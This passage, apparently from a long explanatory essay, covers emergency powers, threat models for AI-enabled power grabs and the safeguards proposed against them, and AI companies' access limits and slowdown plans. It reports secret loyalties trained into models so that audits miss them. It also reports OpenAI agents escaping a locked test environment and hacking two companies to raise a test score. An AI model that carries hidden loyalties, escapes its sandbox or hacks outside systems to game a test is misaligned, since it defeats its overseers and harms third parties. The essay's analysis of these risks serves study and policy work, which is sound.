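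On 5 November, a civilian court judge rejected six other defendants' claims of torture as an afterthought and admitted their statements and interrogation videos as evidence, Nnochiri (2026) reports in *Court admits FG's evidence against six alleged coup plotters*. The judge adjourned the trial until December. Families of the detained officers have called for open trials, according to Naija News' *Alleged Coup Plot* (2026).

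Whatever the courts decide, Nigeria's alleged plot would not appear in Powell and Thyne's list of coups, or in the studies that rely on it, because the arrests came before anyone openly moved against the president.

### Emergencies and democratic decline

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to become less democratic under a state of emergency. If the risk in an ordinary year were 4 percent, for example, it would be 7 percent during an emergency, so most emergencies would still pass without such a decline.

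Governments choose when to declare an emergency, so this estimate has a similar weakness to the coup studies. Wars, riots and terrorist attacks can damage a democracy by themselves and also lead governments to declare emergencies. A leader who already plans to weaken the courts may also be quicker to declare one. The finding supports treating an emergency as a warning sign, but it does not show that the declaration alone caused the decline.

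### Limits that tighten with time

The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a way to make long emergencies difficult to sustain. Under his plan in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the executive could act alone for a week or two while the legislature met. After that, the emergency would end unless legislators renewed it every two months, and each of the first few renewals would need a larger majority than the last. Turkey's parliament had 550 seats in 2016, so the rule would have worked there as follows:

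| Stage of the emergency | Share needed | Votes needed out of 550 |
|---|---|---|
| First week or two | None | None |
| Next two months | More than half | 276 |
| Following two months | 60 percent | 330 |
| Following two months | 70 percent | 385 |
| Every two months after that | 80 percent | 440 |

In July 2016, 346 Turkish deputies voted for the state of emergency. Under Ackerman's rule, the same votes would have been enough to renew it in September, but 39 too few in November. The emergency would then have ended after about four months instead of two years, well before the April 2017 referendum on the presidency. Some opposition deputies might have changed their minds if the government had shown them evidence of a continuing threat. Ackerman's rule is meant to encourage governments to share such evidence, because they have to persuade more of their opponents the longer they want to keep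 their powers. He would also give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, so that they could see the evidence.

After six months, the plan would let just over a fifth of legislators end the emergency even if the danger was real. Ackerman accepts this risk because he thinks that a government facing an obvious threat should be able to win broad support, and that ordinary law should deal with a long-lasting threat.

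Requiring rising majorities also offers no protection where one party controls nearly every seat. In Sierra Leone, the paramilitary force that Stevens created helped his party win 84 of the 85 contested seats in the 1973 election. With that majority, he could have met an 80 percent requirement indefinitely. A government can also use an emergency to pass permanent laws by an ordinary majority.

South Africa's constitution, which Ackerman cites as a precedent, has a milder version of the rule. A state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and each extension can last up to three months. The first extension needs a majority of all members, or 201 of the 400 seats, and every later one needs 60 percent, or 240. The African National Congress held more than 60 percent of the seats until 2019, so for more than twenty years it could have kept renewing an emergency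 without opposition votes. Under Ackerman's rule it would have needed 320 seats, which it never had.

The South African constitution relies on judges as well as votes to limit emergency powers. Courts can decide whether a declaration of emergency, its extension or any measure taken under it is valid, whereas French judges refused to review de Gaulle's decision to invoke Article 16. South Africa's parliament also can't protect officials from liability for unlawful acts during an emergency. Turkey's first decree gave officials that protection.

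But these rules apply only if a government declares a state of emergency. During the covid-19 pandemic the South African government instead declared a state of disaster under an ordinary 2002 law, which let a minister extend it one month at a time without a vote in parliament. The state of disaster lasted from March 2020 to April 2022. Disaster powers are narrower than emergency powers, since they do not allow the government to suspend constitutional rights, and the pandemic was a real danger. Still, the case shows that a government can avoid strict limits on one power by using another.

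About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. *Emergencies* (2022), by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, uses natural disasters to test what difference the content of these provisions makes. This avoids part of the problem with studying coups, because a government cannot choose when an earthquake happens, and the ruler's strength does not affect whether one occurs.

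Bjørnskov and Voigt found that more people died in disasters of similar severity when the constitution gave the executive more advantages in an emergency. Of the explanations they considered, they thought the most plausible was that governments used disasters as a pretext to increase their power. They also found that basic human rights suffered more after a disaster in countries where it was easier to declare an emergency.

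This is some of the best available evidence that constitutional limits restrain governments in practice. But it applies only indirectly to coups because an earthquake, unlike a coup attempt, gives a leader no reason to suspect his own officers. Countries also choose their constitutions, and those with strict emergency rules may have stronger courts, a freer press or better-run rescue services, which could explain some of the difference in deaths and rights.

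## Proposed safeguards against AI power grabs and who would hold them

Constitutional limits on leaders depend on people refusing to help break them. Conscripts in Algeria refused to follow the rebel generals in 1961, and the former commanders of Brazil's army and air force testified that they had refused to help Jair Bolsonaro overturn an election. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, because a leader whose soldiers and civil servants were AI systems would have far fewer people to persuade.

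Forethought is a research organisation that studies how societies could prepare for very capable AI. Its report deals with AI systems that surpass the best human experts at skills useful for seizing power, such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. A general, a sitting president or the head of an AI company might use them, so "AI-enabled power grab" describes the danger better than "coup".

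No AI-enabled coup has tested the safeguards that Forethought proposes. Claims about how well they would work or how someone might misuse them are therefore conjecture, though governments have misused some similar powers.

### Three risk factors

AI systems could be openly loyal to the leader of an institution. Forethought imagines an army that hurries to replace soldiers with robots because it fears a rival country. The developer trains the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority, so in some situations the robots carry out illegal orders. The head of state would not need to control every unit to stage a coup, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

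Someone could also build secret loyalties into AI systems. A chief executive might tell the AI systems that do a company's research to make the next generation loyal to him. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, and eventually to systems the company sells to the army. In 2025 Forethought believed it would be very difficult to do this to a prominent model without anyone noticing, because it still took a lot of technical work. Once AI systems can do that work, fewer people will be able to notice.

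*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) reports that it is already possible to train secret loyalties into open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. These loyalties can go undetected in a black-box audit, in which the auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs. This is good evidence that outsiders could miss a secret loyalty, but weaker evidence that an executive could insert one unnoticed, because a researcher working on a downloaded model does not have to hide the work from colleagues.

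The remaining risk factor is exclusive access. Companies have good reasons not to release a model that can design weapons or break into computer networks. But Forethought warns that executives could demand unmonitored access for themselves, citing productivity or legal liability, and that heads of state and military leaders could do the same, citing national security. A restriction meant to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists would then leave those capabilities with the people best placed to seize power. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state with exclusive access stages a cyberattack, blames a foreign country and uses the attack to justify emergency powers.

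### Rules that require obedience to the law

Forethought wants developers to write model specs that require AI systems to follow the law. It also wants the specs to forbid helping anyone bypass a company's security or insert a secret loyalty into an AI system, since inserting a secret loyalty may not be illegal in itself. If training made the systems follow these specs, government AI systems would refuse a president's order to arrest members of parliament without legal grounds.

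*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) develops the same idea for AI agents, which it defines as systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. On a Lawfare podcast, O'Keefe contrasted law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which are perfectly loyal and willing to break the law for the person they serve. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), the proposal borrows from the law of agency, under which someone who acts for another person must still obey the law. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) calls for governments to verify that AI agents will obey the law before giving them any official power.

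Such a rule would work better against an illegal seizure of power than against a leader who can change the law. Turkey's emergency decrees had the force of law, so a law-following AI system in the passport office would probably have cancelled the dismissed officials' passports. It might have refused if its developers had trained it to put the constitution above other laws, but then it would have decided a constitutional dispute before any court did.

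A leader can also use existing laws against his opponents. Governments seldom have the staff to enforce every law fully, and Forethought warns that cheap AI labour would let them pursue critics for offences they ignore in others. An AI system could follow the law in each case and still help to entrench the incumbent. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful when AI systems take them at superhuman speed or on a vast scale. Many laws also depend on intent, and it is unclear how to apply that concept to a machine. More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI at a workshop in August 2025, but LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) does not claim that they reached a consensus.

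Somebody also has to decide what an unclear rule means, and Forethought considers three ways of doing this, all of them risky:

- Developers could train AI systems to follow the intentions of whoever wrote the model spec. The writers would then have far too much power, because they might have intentions that no other reader could find in the text.
- The systems could follow the predicted judgments of a committee, but the committee could then stage a coup by issuing rulings. Supreme courts cannot do this today, because soldiers would be unlikely to obey judges who baselessly claimed the right to govern.
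- The systems could interpret the text for themselves, in which case someone might find a loophole that nobody had anticipated.

Forethought suggests asking the systems to predict what a committee would decide in good faith, but concedes that this is less well defined. Its firmest recommendation is that developers test models and specs on a huge range of unlikely cases. It also wants several independent groups to run these tests, and developers to publish their specs, with redactions for military systems. This would make it harder to hide a rule that favours one leader. But someone must still choose the correct answer to each test case, and in a constitutional crisis the people choosing may belong to one side.

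### Audits for secret loyalties

The audits Forethought proposes are meant to find loyalties that ordinary tests miss. Auditors would examine a model's internal workings and training data, and ideally also the code used to train it and that code's full change history.

An auditor with that much access would learn a company's most valuable secrets and influence whether governments trusted its models. A corrupt auditor could clear an ally's model, condemn a rival's or sell those secrets. Forethought also wants auditors to have the latest research on detecting secret loyalties, which would help a dishonest auditor conceal one. To reduce conflicts of interest, it recommends independent outside auditors. If a company refuses to give them full access, its own staff would carry out the deeper checks. This protects trade secrets, but people who work for the chief executive would then do the part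 of the audit most likely to expose him.

An auditor's independence also depends on who can remove them. An auditor who could lose their job as easily as the members of Turkey's review commission would have reason to avoid findings that embarrass the government.

Auditors need advanced AI tools of their own. If one developer is far ahead of the others, only its own models may be good enough to examine its next one, and those models might have the same hidden loyalty they are being used to detect. This is one reason Forethought advises against a single centralised AI project unless other risks make it necessary.

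### Security against insiders

Forethought considers senior executives the most serious insider threat, so it wants security rules that bind them too. Different teams would control different stages of a model's development, and several people would review all the code. Several people might also have to approve any use of a model without guardrails (the training and monitoring that stop models from helping with harmful requests).

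Staff would also take a digital fingerprint of each finished model, which is a short code calculated from the model's parameters, and keep copies of the code in several safe places. If anyone later altered the model, a new calculation would give a different code. The method cannot expose a loyalty inserted during training, because the model would already be compromised when staff fingerprinted it.

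The people who run these controls decide who can work on the most powerful models. A security chief could shut out the employees most likely to object to an abuse, or become a threat himself, as Iraq's security chief did in 1973. Dividing the work among teams protects against this only if the teams do not all report to the same executive.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) studied the risks of models that companies use internally, sometimes without ever releasing them. They fear that a company could accumulate power without anyone outside noticing. They recommend basing levels of access on need, and possibly security clearance, and having a special board supervise decisions about internal use.

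These access rules could backfire. A government that issued the clearances could keep its critics away from the models. As AI systems took over more of the research, fewer employees would need access, and a rule based on need could leave only a handful of executives with it. Forethought therefore wants many employees to keep their access, and their influence over development, even after AI systems can replace them. Stix and colleagues also propose sharing information about internal models with cleared staff and government agencies. That would make a powerful model harder to keep secret, but knowing about a model isn't enough to stop its misuse.

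### Logs and the people who read them

Some misuse is hard to recognise from a single request. For example, an attacker and a security engineer may both ask a model to find weaknesses in a computer network. Forethought suggests that companies allow such work, log it, and later check it against the duties of the person who did it. Projects using large amounts of computing power would need approval from more people.

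The reviewers would see what their colleagues had asked the models, perhaps including questions about how to report wrongdoing or form a trade union. False alarms would also give them power. Suppose a company's staff hold 50,000 sessions with its models each day, and the monitoring software wrongly flags one in a thousand. That would produce 50 false alarms a day, and a reviewer could pursue only those involving people he wanted to remove. Poorly chosen warning signs would make this easier. Turkey's navy, for instance, counted good evaluations from superiors as grounds for suspicion.

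Forethought proposes sharing important logs with several trusted parties and giving whistleblowers secure channels and protection from retaliation. It also proposes that AI systems alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. An alert would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove a plot, since a researcher testing the safeguards might make the same request.

### Sharing capabilities

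A monopoly on advanced AI is dangerous even if the person who holds it has broken no rules. Forethought therefore recommends sharing capabilities, and varies the recipients according to what the AI can do:

| Capability | Who should have access or oversight |
|---|---|
| Military research | Several government bodies should oversee it; no wide sharing |
| Hacking and network defence | First the people who secure critical systems, then others |
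| AI research | Employees from several teams, auditors and evaluation organisations |
| Strategy and general intellectual work | The public where possible; otherwise many people inside and outside government |

Sharing hacking capabilities with defenders first would let them fix weaknesses before attackers could exploit them. But a defender who finds a weakness could use it instead of reporting it, so Forethought wants several parties to monitor this work closely. Keeping a dangerous capability from everyone is not fully safe either, because the first person to get around the guardrails would be the only one who had it.

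Whoever draws up the list of recipients could fill it with allies. For strategic capabilities, Forethought tries to prevent this by putting both the executive and the legislature, members of several parties, auditors and trusted foreign governments on the list. They would get the same level of access as the head of state and the company's executives. Opposition members would be more useful than an extra agency under the same president, because they have a reason to look for abuses and do not depend on him for their jobs. But each new recipient might also leak a dangerous model. Forethought accepts this risk for strategic advice, much of which it thinks would benefit society, but not for weapons.

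### Divided control of military AI

Forethought proposes two ways to keep one person from commanding too many autonomous weapons. Junior officers could each control a small group of weapons, so a general would still have to go through human subordinates. Alternatively, orders to a large group of weapons could require approval from several people, and from more people for major changes of plan. A court might also be able to veto illegal orders.

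Both arrangements would restore some of the human ability to refuse orders that automation removes. They would also let a few officers or judges block a legitimate defence or delay it until too late, as Baghdad's control of air support did at Mehran in 1986. Forethought's first option would cause less delay because it follows the normal chain of command, but it would give less protection if all the junior officers are loyal to the same general.

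Buying weapons from several suppliers limits the damage that one company's secret loyalty could do. This resembles counterbalancing, although machines would not resent a better-equipped rival as soldiers might. Forethought adds that the suppliers must also design their weapons with AI from different developers. Otherwise a single compromised model could affect all the weapons, or a hacker could exploit a weakness they share.

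It also suggests a remote off-switch that would work even if the AI malfunctioned. The switch would help stop a coup, but a plotter who controlled it could disable the forces defending the government. Requiring several people to operate it would make this harder, but might also delay stopping weapons that had already started firing.

A more speculative proposal would forbid AI weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, so human soldiers would have to handle any human uprising. Forethought would still allow the weapons to act inside the country against foreign invaders or hostile AI systems. A leader might therefore call protesters foreign fighters, so someone outside his command would need the power to reject that claim.

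### Hypothetical: a minister takes over a developer's models

Suppose a minister announces that she suspects a secret loyalty in the AI models that run her country's tax office and part of its army's supply system. She says the developer's chief executive could use them to paralyse the government. Citing an emergency, she suspends him and puts twelve officials in charge of the models. She refuses to publish the evidence because it might help other developers hide secret loyalties.

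A judge could hear the evidence in private with independent auditors present, but a clean audit would not settle the matter, because current methods can miss a secret loyalty. The minister could cite the clean result as evidence that the executive had hidden it well, much as Suharto's officials argued about hidden communists. If auditors held a digital fingerprint of the model from before the takeover, they could at least check that they were examining the original model, not one in which her officials had planted the loyalty.

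The twelve officials could use the models as well as examine them. If they removed the guardrails for their investigation, they would gain the kind of access they feared the executive had. A safer order would limit them to agreed tests, require approval from people outside the ministry, and have the logs sent to a parliamentary committee that includes opposition members. A court would need the power to end the takeover.

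**How far beyond the suspected plot would the powers reach?** The tax office and the army could switch off the suspect models without giving the minister control of them. Taking over the developer's other products or dismissing its researchers would need a separate justification. Switching off a model is practical only if another supplier can provide a replacement, so a government that depends on one developer has a stronger excuse to take over that developer.

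**Would the powers end?** The order might lapse after thirty days, but if officials had copied the models by then, the minister could keep the power it granted. A fingerprint wouldn't reveal the copying, because it only shows whether someone has altered a model. Independent investigators could prevent this by keeping the models on computers outside the ministry and letting officials test them only there.

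If the loyalty were real, waiting for a court could give the executive time to act. That is a good reason to let the government switch off the models at once, but a much weaker reason to let it use them. The minister might be right about the executive and still be using him as a pretext.

### Installing allies and striking first

A leader who reads Forethought's warning might decide that someone will eventually use AI to seize power and that it should be someone on his own side. He might appoint friends as auditors, give security clearances to his supporters or speed up his country's AI development. He might also seize power before a rival could. The officers who kidnapped Indonesia's generals in 1965 said they were preventing a coup. Safeguards could make such a power grab easier, because each appointment of a loyalist would look like a precaution.

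The best reply is that the people he would need to help him have reason to fear his success. After a conventional coup, the new ruler still depends on officers and officials, so he has some reason to keep his promises to them. Forethought expects that a leader who took power with AI could replace even his closest allies. If they understand this in advance, they have good reason to join his opponents and defend the safeguards. Members of such a coalition would not have to trust one another completely, as long as each could see what the others were doing and had some power to stop it.

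A coalition could also protect safeguards that a leader wanted to remove. A government cannot rewrite an AI company's terms of service on its own, though it can pressure a supplier in other ways. Forethought adds that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so even safeguards that a determined leader could dismantle might prevent most attempts. Nobody knows how many potential usurpers fit this description.

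Forethought also appeals to the veil of ignorance, a philosophical idea in which people choose rules without knowing what position they will hold. Suppose ten groups have an equal chance of being able to seize power with AI. Each has a 10 percent chance of ruling and a 90 percent chance of living under someone else's rule. If a group would gain *G* by ruling and lose *L* by being ruled, compared with continuing to share power, a contest would be worth it only when

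0.1 × *G* > 0.9 × *L*.

The gain would therefore have to be more than nine times the loss. It probably would not be for most groups, since they already have a share of power and could lose everything.

The argument weakens once a group pulls ahead. With a 60 percent chance of winning, it would need a gain only two-thirds as large as the loss to break even. This supports the claim in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI starts to improve very rapidly. The paper recommends keeping access to frontier AI open to many parties, distributing data centres across democratic countries, and making it more likely that the people with most influence over AI are responsible and accountable. The last recommendation is sensible, but most factions consider themselves the responsible ones, so they could also use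 it to justify appointing allies.

### The debate over pivotal acts

Some people have argued that the first developer of safe, very advanced AI should use it to stop everyone else from building dangerous systems. They call such a step a pivotal act, meaning a single action by one group that changes humanity's course. They worry most about an AI system escaping human control, rather than a person seizing power. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the example of destroying all GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI. He argued that any AI able to prevent every other dangerous project would be too powerful for its limits alone to make it safe.

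Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, had heard dozens of people argue for pivotal acts. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he argued that the first developer of advanced AI should not attack its competitors, though he accepted that advanced AI could cause human extinction and that someone would probably build a dangerous version if the world let every project continue. Before the developer could attack, he argued, it would probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it could demonstrate to influential outsiders who could then help introduce regulation.

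Critch also thought that even planning a pivotal act would do harm. The developer would have to hire people willing to break into other companies' systems or destroy their property, and such people might not trust one another. Competitors would learn of the plan as staff changed jobs, and fear of an attack would lead them to take more risks to develop powerful AI first. Koga's research on dictators suggests that officers who expect a purge may similarly strike before it happens.

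Critch thought that humanity should have ways to shut down an out-of-control AI system, such as electromagnetic pulses that disable computer hardware. But he objected to AI developers being the ones who planned to build them.

In a comment on the essay, John Wentworth doubted that demonstrations would persuade governments to stop dangerous AI. He said governments had not banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, even though scientists had shown how alarming the results could be. He thought one group was far more likely to carry out a pivotal act alone than all the major governments were to agree on one, even allowing for the hostility that acting alone would provoke. He also complained that Critch had listed the problems of acting alone without comparing them with the difficulty of acting together.

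That is a fair criticism, but acting alone may be harder than Wentworth suggests. Another commenter pointed out that governments would treat a group that had destroyed the world's GPUs as an enemy and rebuild the chip factories. The group would then have to defeat those governments militarily or persuade them to accept its plans. Wentworth agreed that the group would need a way to stop anyone from making new chips. If it had to rule by force to do so, its pivotal act would be an AI-enabled power grab, even if it sincerely wanted to prevent a disaster.

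*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) proposes that many countries and companies share work such as making the internet much more secure and building a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters to disable computers that appear to be running rogue AI. Each would build or install only part of the system, so none would have to threaten the others by acting alone.

Yudkowsky objected that such a system would have to monitor every computer in the world. He asked what would happen to countries that refused, and who would control any drones used against their leaders. "Are we quite sure this world dictatorship stays friendly to its citizens?" he wrote. Critch had divided up the construction of the network but had not said who could order it to fire. If several governments had to agree, no single one could use it to disable a rival's computers, but any of them could block a shutdown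 to protect its own AI project.

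## Access limits and slowdown plans led by AI companies

Critch wanted many countries and companies to share control of any measures against dangerous AI. But in 2026 two leading developers, Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), decided on their own who could use their models' most advanced hacking capabilities. Executives and employees at both companies also asked governments to help slow the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Critics suspect that the companies are protecting their lead.

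### Project Glasswing and the Mythos models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company did not release the model to the public, but started Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use it to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic argued that the work was urgent because such skills would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely.

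The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The total is Anthropic's own, but a company like Microsoft can check a flaw in its own code, so outsiders had better evidence of this danger than they usually have of a coup plot.

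Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, after working with its partners, open-source maintainers and the US government. But *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself set the security criteria for joining. The government also had some say over the next model, Mythos 5. After export controls interrupted access, Anthropic restored it for some American organisations with official approval.

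Access has since widened. In August Anthropic let customers on its Enterprise plans scan their own code with Mythos 5, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. It also offered $35 million in credits for open-source security. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for access to Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules and three levels of access. Applicants must identify themselves, describe their security work and confirm that they have the controls required for the level they want. Independent researchers can apply too, but only for the level called Defense.

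By November, vetted security teams and life scientists could apply to use the newest model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic says it limits access because people could use such a model to create cyberattacks or dangerous weapons.

### OpenAI's limits on Astra

OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, raised the same problem. In August the company warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking skills in the model. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had them. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

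OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two reasons for caution: criminals might misuse Astra, and the model might attack computers without being asked. OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, and it refused 91.5 percent of them in tests that used tricks to get around its safeguards, compared with 59 percent for the previous model. Other defences, such as separate software that checks requests, would have to stop the remaining 8.5 percent.

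OpenAI therefore planned to release Astra generally but let only a small group of "alpha testers" use it for advanced cybersecurity work. More defenders would get this access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In its announcement, the company did not name the testers or explain how it chose them.

Both companies adopted their limits mainly to prevent cyberattacks and, in Anthropic's case, biological misuse. Neither presented the limits as protection against power grabs. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Anthropic's page on Mythos 5.2 mentions an outside body that reviews who gets access.

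### Keeping a capability from attackers

Forethought recommends giving hacking capabilities to defenders first, and both companies have broadly done so. But withholding a capability from attackers can mean that only the developer and the organisations it chooses have access. By default, Anthropic requires 30-day data retention for Mythos users so that it can look for misuse. This offers some protection against a dishonest partner but much less against a dishonest Anthropic executive, because the company runs the monitoring.

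Since April, fewer abilities have been reserved for users with special access. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic offers more widely with safeguards that block or limit work in risky areas. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos scored 75.3 percent and Fable 74.6, so users without special access get nearly the same help with much of their work. The restricted skills still matter because they include hacking, which Forethought considers useful for seizing power. Anyone at Anthropic who can switch off the safeguards can use those skills.

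Early access also has commercial value. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so it could help them against competitors that Anthropic left out. Zafran (2026), another security company, advertised its own early access under the headline "Anthropic Selects Zafran for Mythos-Class Cyberdefense". OpenAI also has a commercial interest in deciding who gets Astra's full capabilities, since Fortune (2026) reports that it regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

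### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. A week later, on 28 July, employees of AI developers published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors.

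All 1,134 people who had signed by that day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worked at companies building frontier AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) explains that they wanted the means to slow development if it ever became necessary, not an immediate slowdown.

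The argument for preparing early is that companies and governments may need an agreement within months but take years to learn how to verify one. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, argues that without this preparation they might fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so each has a reason to keep going even if all would prefer a slower race.

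### Amodei's three steps

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further that September and called for an immediate slowdown in development. Amodei argued that AI systems were increasingly helping to build the next generation, and that this could advance AI faster than people's ability to understand and control it. He also feared that in six to twelve months a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

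Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn from current models how deception and cheating arise and how to prevent them. He believes an extra year or two of such research could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster. During a slowdown, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe.

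His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. They would need government help, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
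3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking whether each side complied.

The third step is the hardest. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model, built by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a race between two AI developers. The outcome depends on the gap between the developers, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize. In one outcome, both developers would prefer to pause, but each fears the other will cheat. In another, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. Amodei wants to prevent the second outcome by limiting chip exports to China, but the model suggests that this kind of race ends when the follower becomes more afraid of a catastrophe rather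 than when it has fewer chips.

Verification is another obstacle. Amodei took the US-Soviet arms talks of the Cold War as a precedent. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. His plan therefore starts with evaluators inside the companies.

OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman agreed to admit such evaluators too. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who lead xAI and Google DeepMind, also supported the essay. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

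### From an essay to proposed laws

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for American legislation. He calls for risk assessments, compulsory testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that builds its own successors, and control over the general pace of progress.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes Amodei's proposal to make companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block the training or use of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei did not propose specific thresholds, so whoever sets them would have much of the power.

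Anthropic has adopted a shorter waiting period of 14 days. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the company also postponed the first main stage of training its next model from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

A pause in releases can increase AI companies' exclusive access to their newest models. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought companies were unlikely to slow their research but could keep new capabilities from the public. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) recommends letting research continue at full speed and testing models before release, as governments do with medicines. That might protect the public from unsafe products, but the companies' private models would keep improving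 while everyone else waited. Amodei's proposals address this better because they also restrict training and internal use.

Other critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei considers even a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build such systems first and people would lose the benefits of AI.

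### Rules that rivals cannot meet

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that industries tend to capture the rules meant to restrain them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* applies this argument to plans to slow AI development. Established companies can afford evaluators, audits and lawyers that new competitors may not be able to afford. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, says Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could shut it down.

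Amodei's answer is to regulate only frontier companies. BestHub reports that Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations by developers with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. This would exempt most start-ups, though some told Lawfare that they still face higher compliance costs under revenue thresholds.

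Companies close to catching up with the leaders would have more reason to worry. If audits and evaluators cost each company $50 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 10 percent of it on compliance, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.1 percent. A well-funded challenger might also cross the research threshold before it had sold anything.

Other parts of the plan could hurt leading companies more than followers. Anthropic's own waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier. If Congress copied that rule, a company three months ahead might have to go 90 days without using its best model for research, while a follower could keep using its own. The effect on competition therefore depends on details that Amodei's outline doesn't specify.

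Once an open-weight model is public, its developer cannot vet users, monitor their requests or withdraw it. Developers of these models therefore object that a law requiring such controls would in effect ban powerful open-weight models. Such a law would also remove some of the closed companies' strongest competitors.

In July 2026, supporters of open models published a letter defending them. They said that learning from existing technology and improving it had driven innovation since the open-source software movement began. Anthropic did not sign (Willison, 2026). Three days later, Amodei replied that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". But he warned that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and he called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Such a crackdown would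 protect Anthropic's investment as well as American security.

The letter's supporters argue convincingly that widely available models make it harder for a few companies to monopolise AI. But no one can undo a dangerous release. A rule that covered only specific hacking or biological skills would harm open development less than a general limit on model size, though developers would still need a reliable way to remove those skills before publishing a model.

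### Commercial benefit and bad faith

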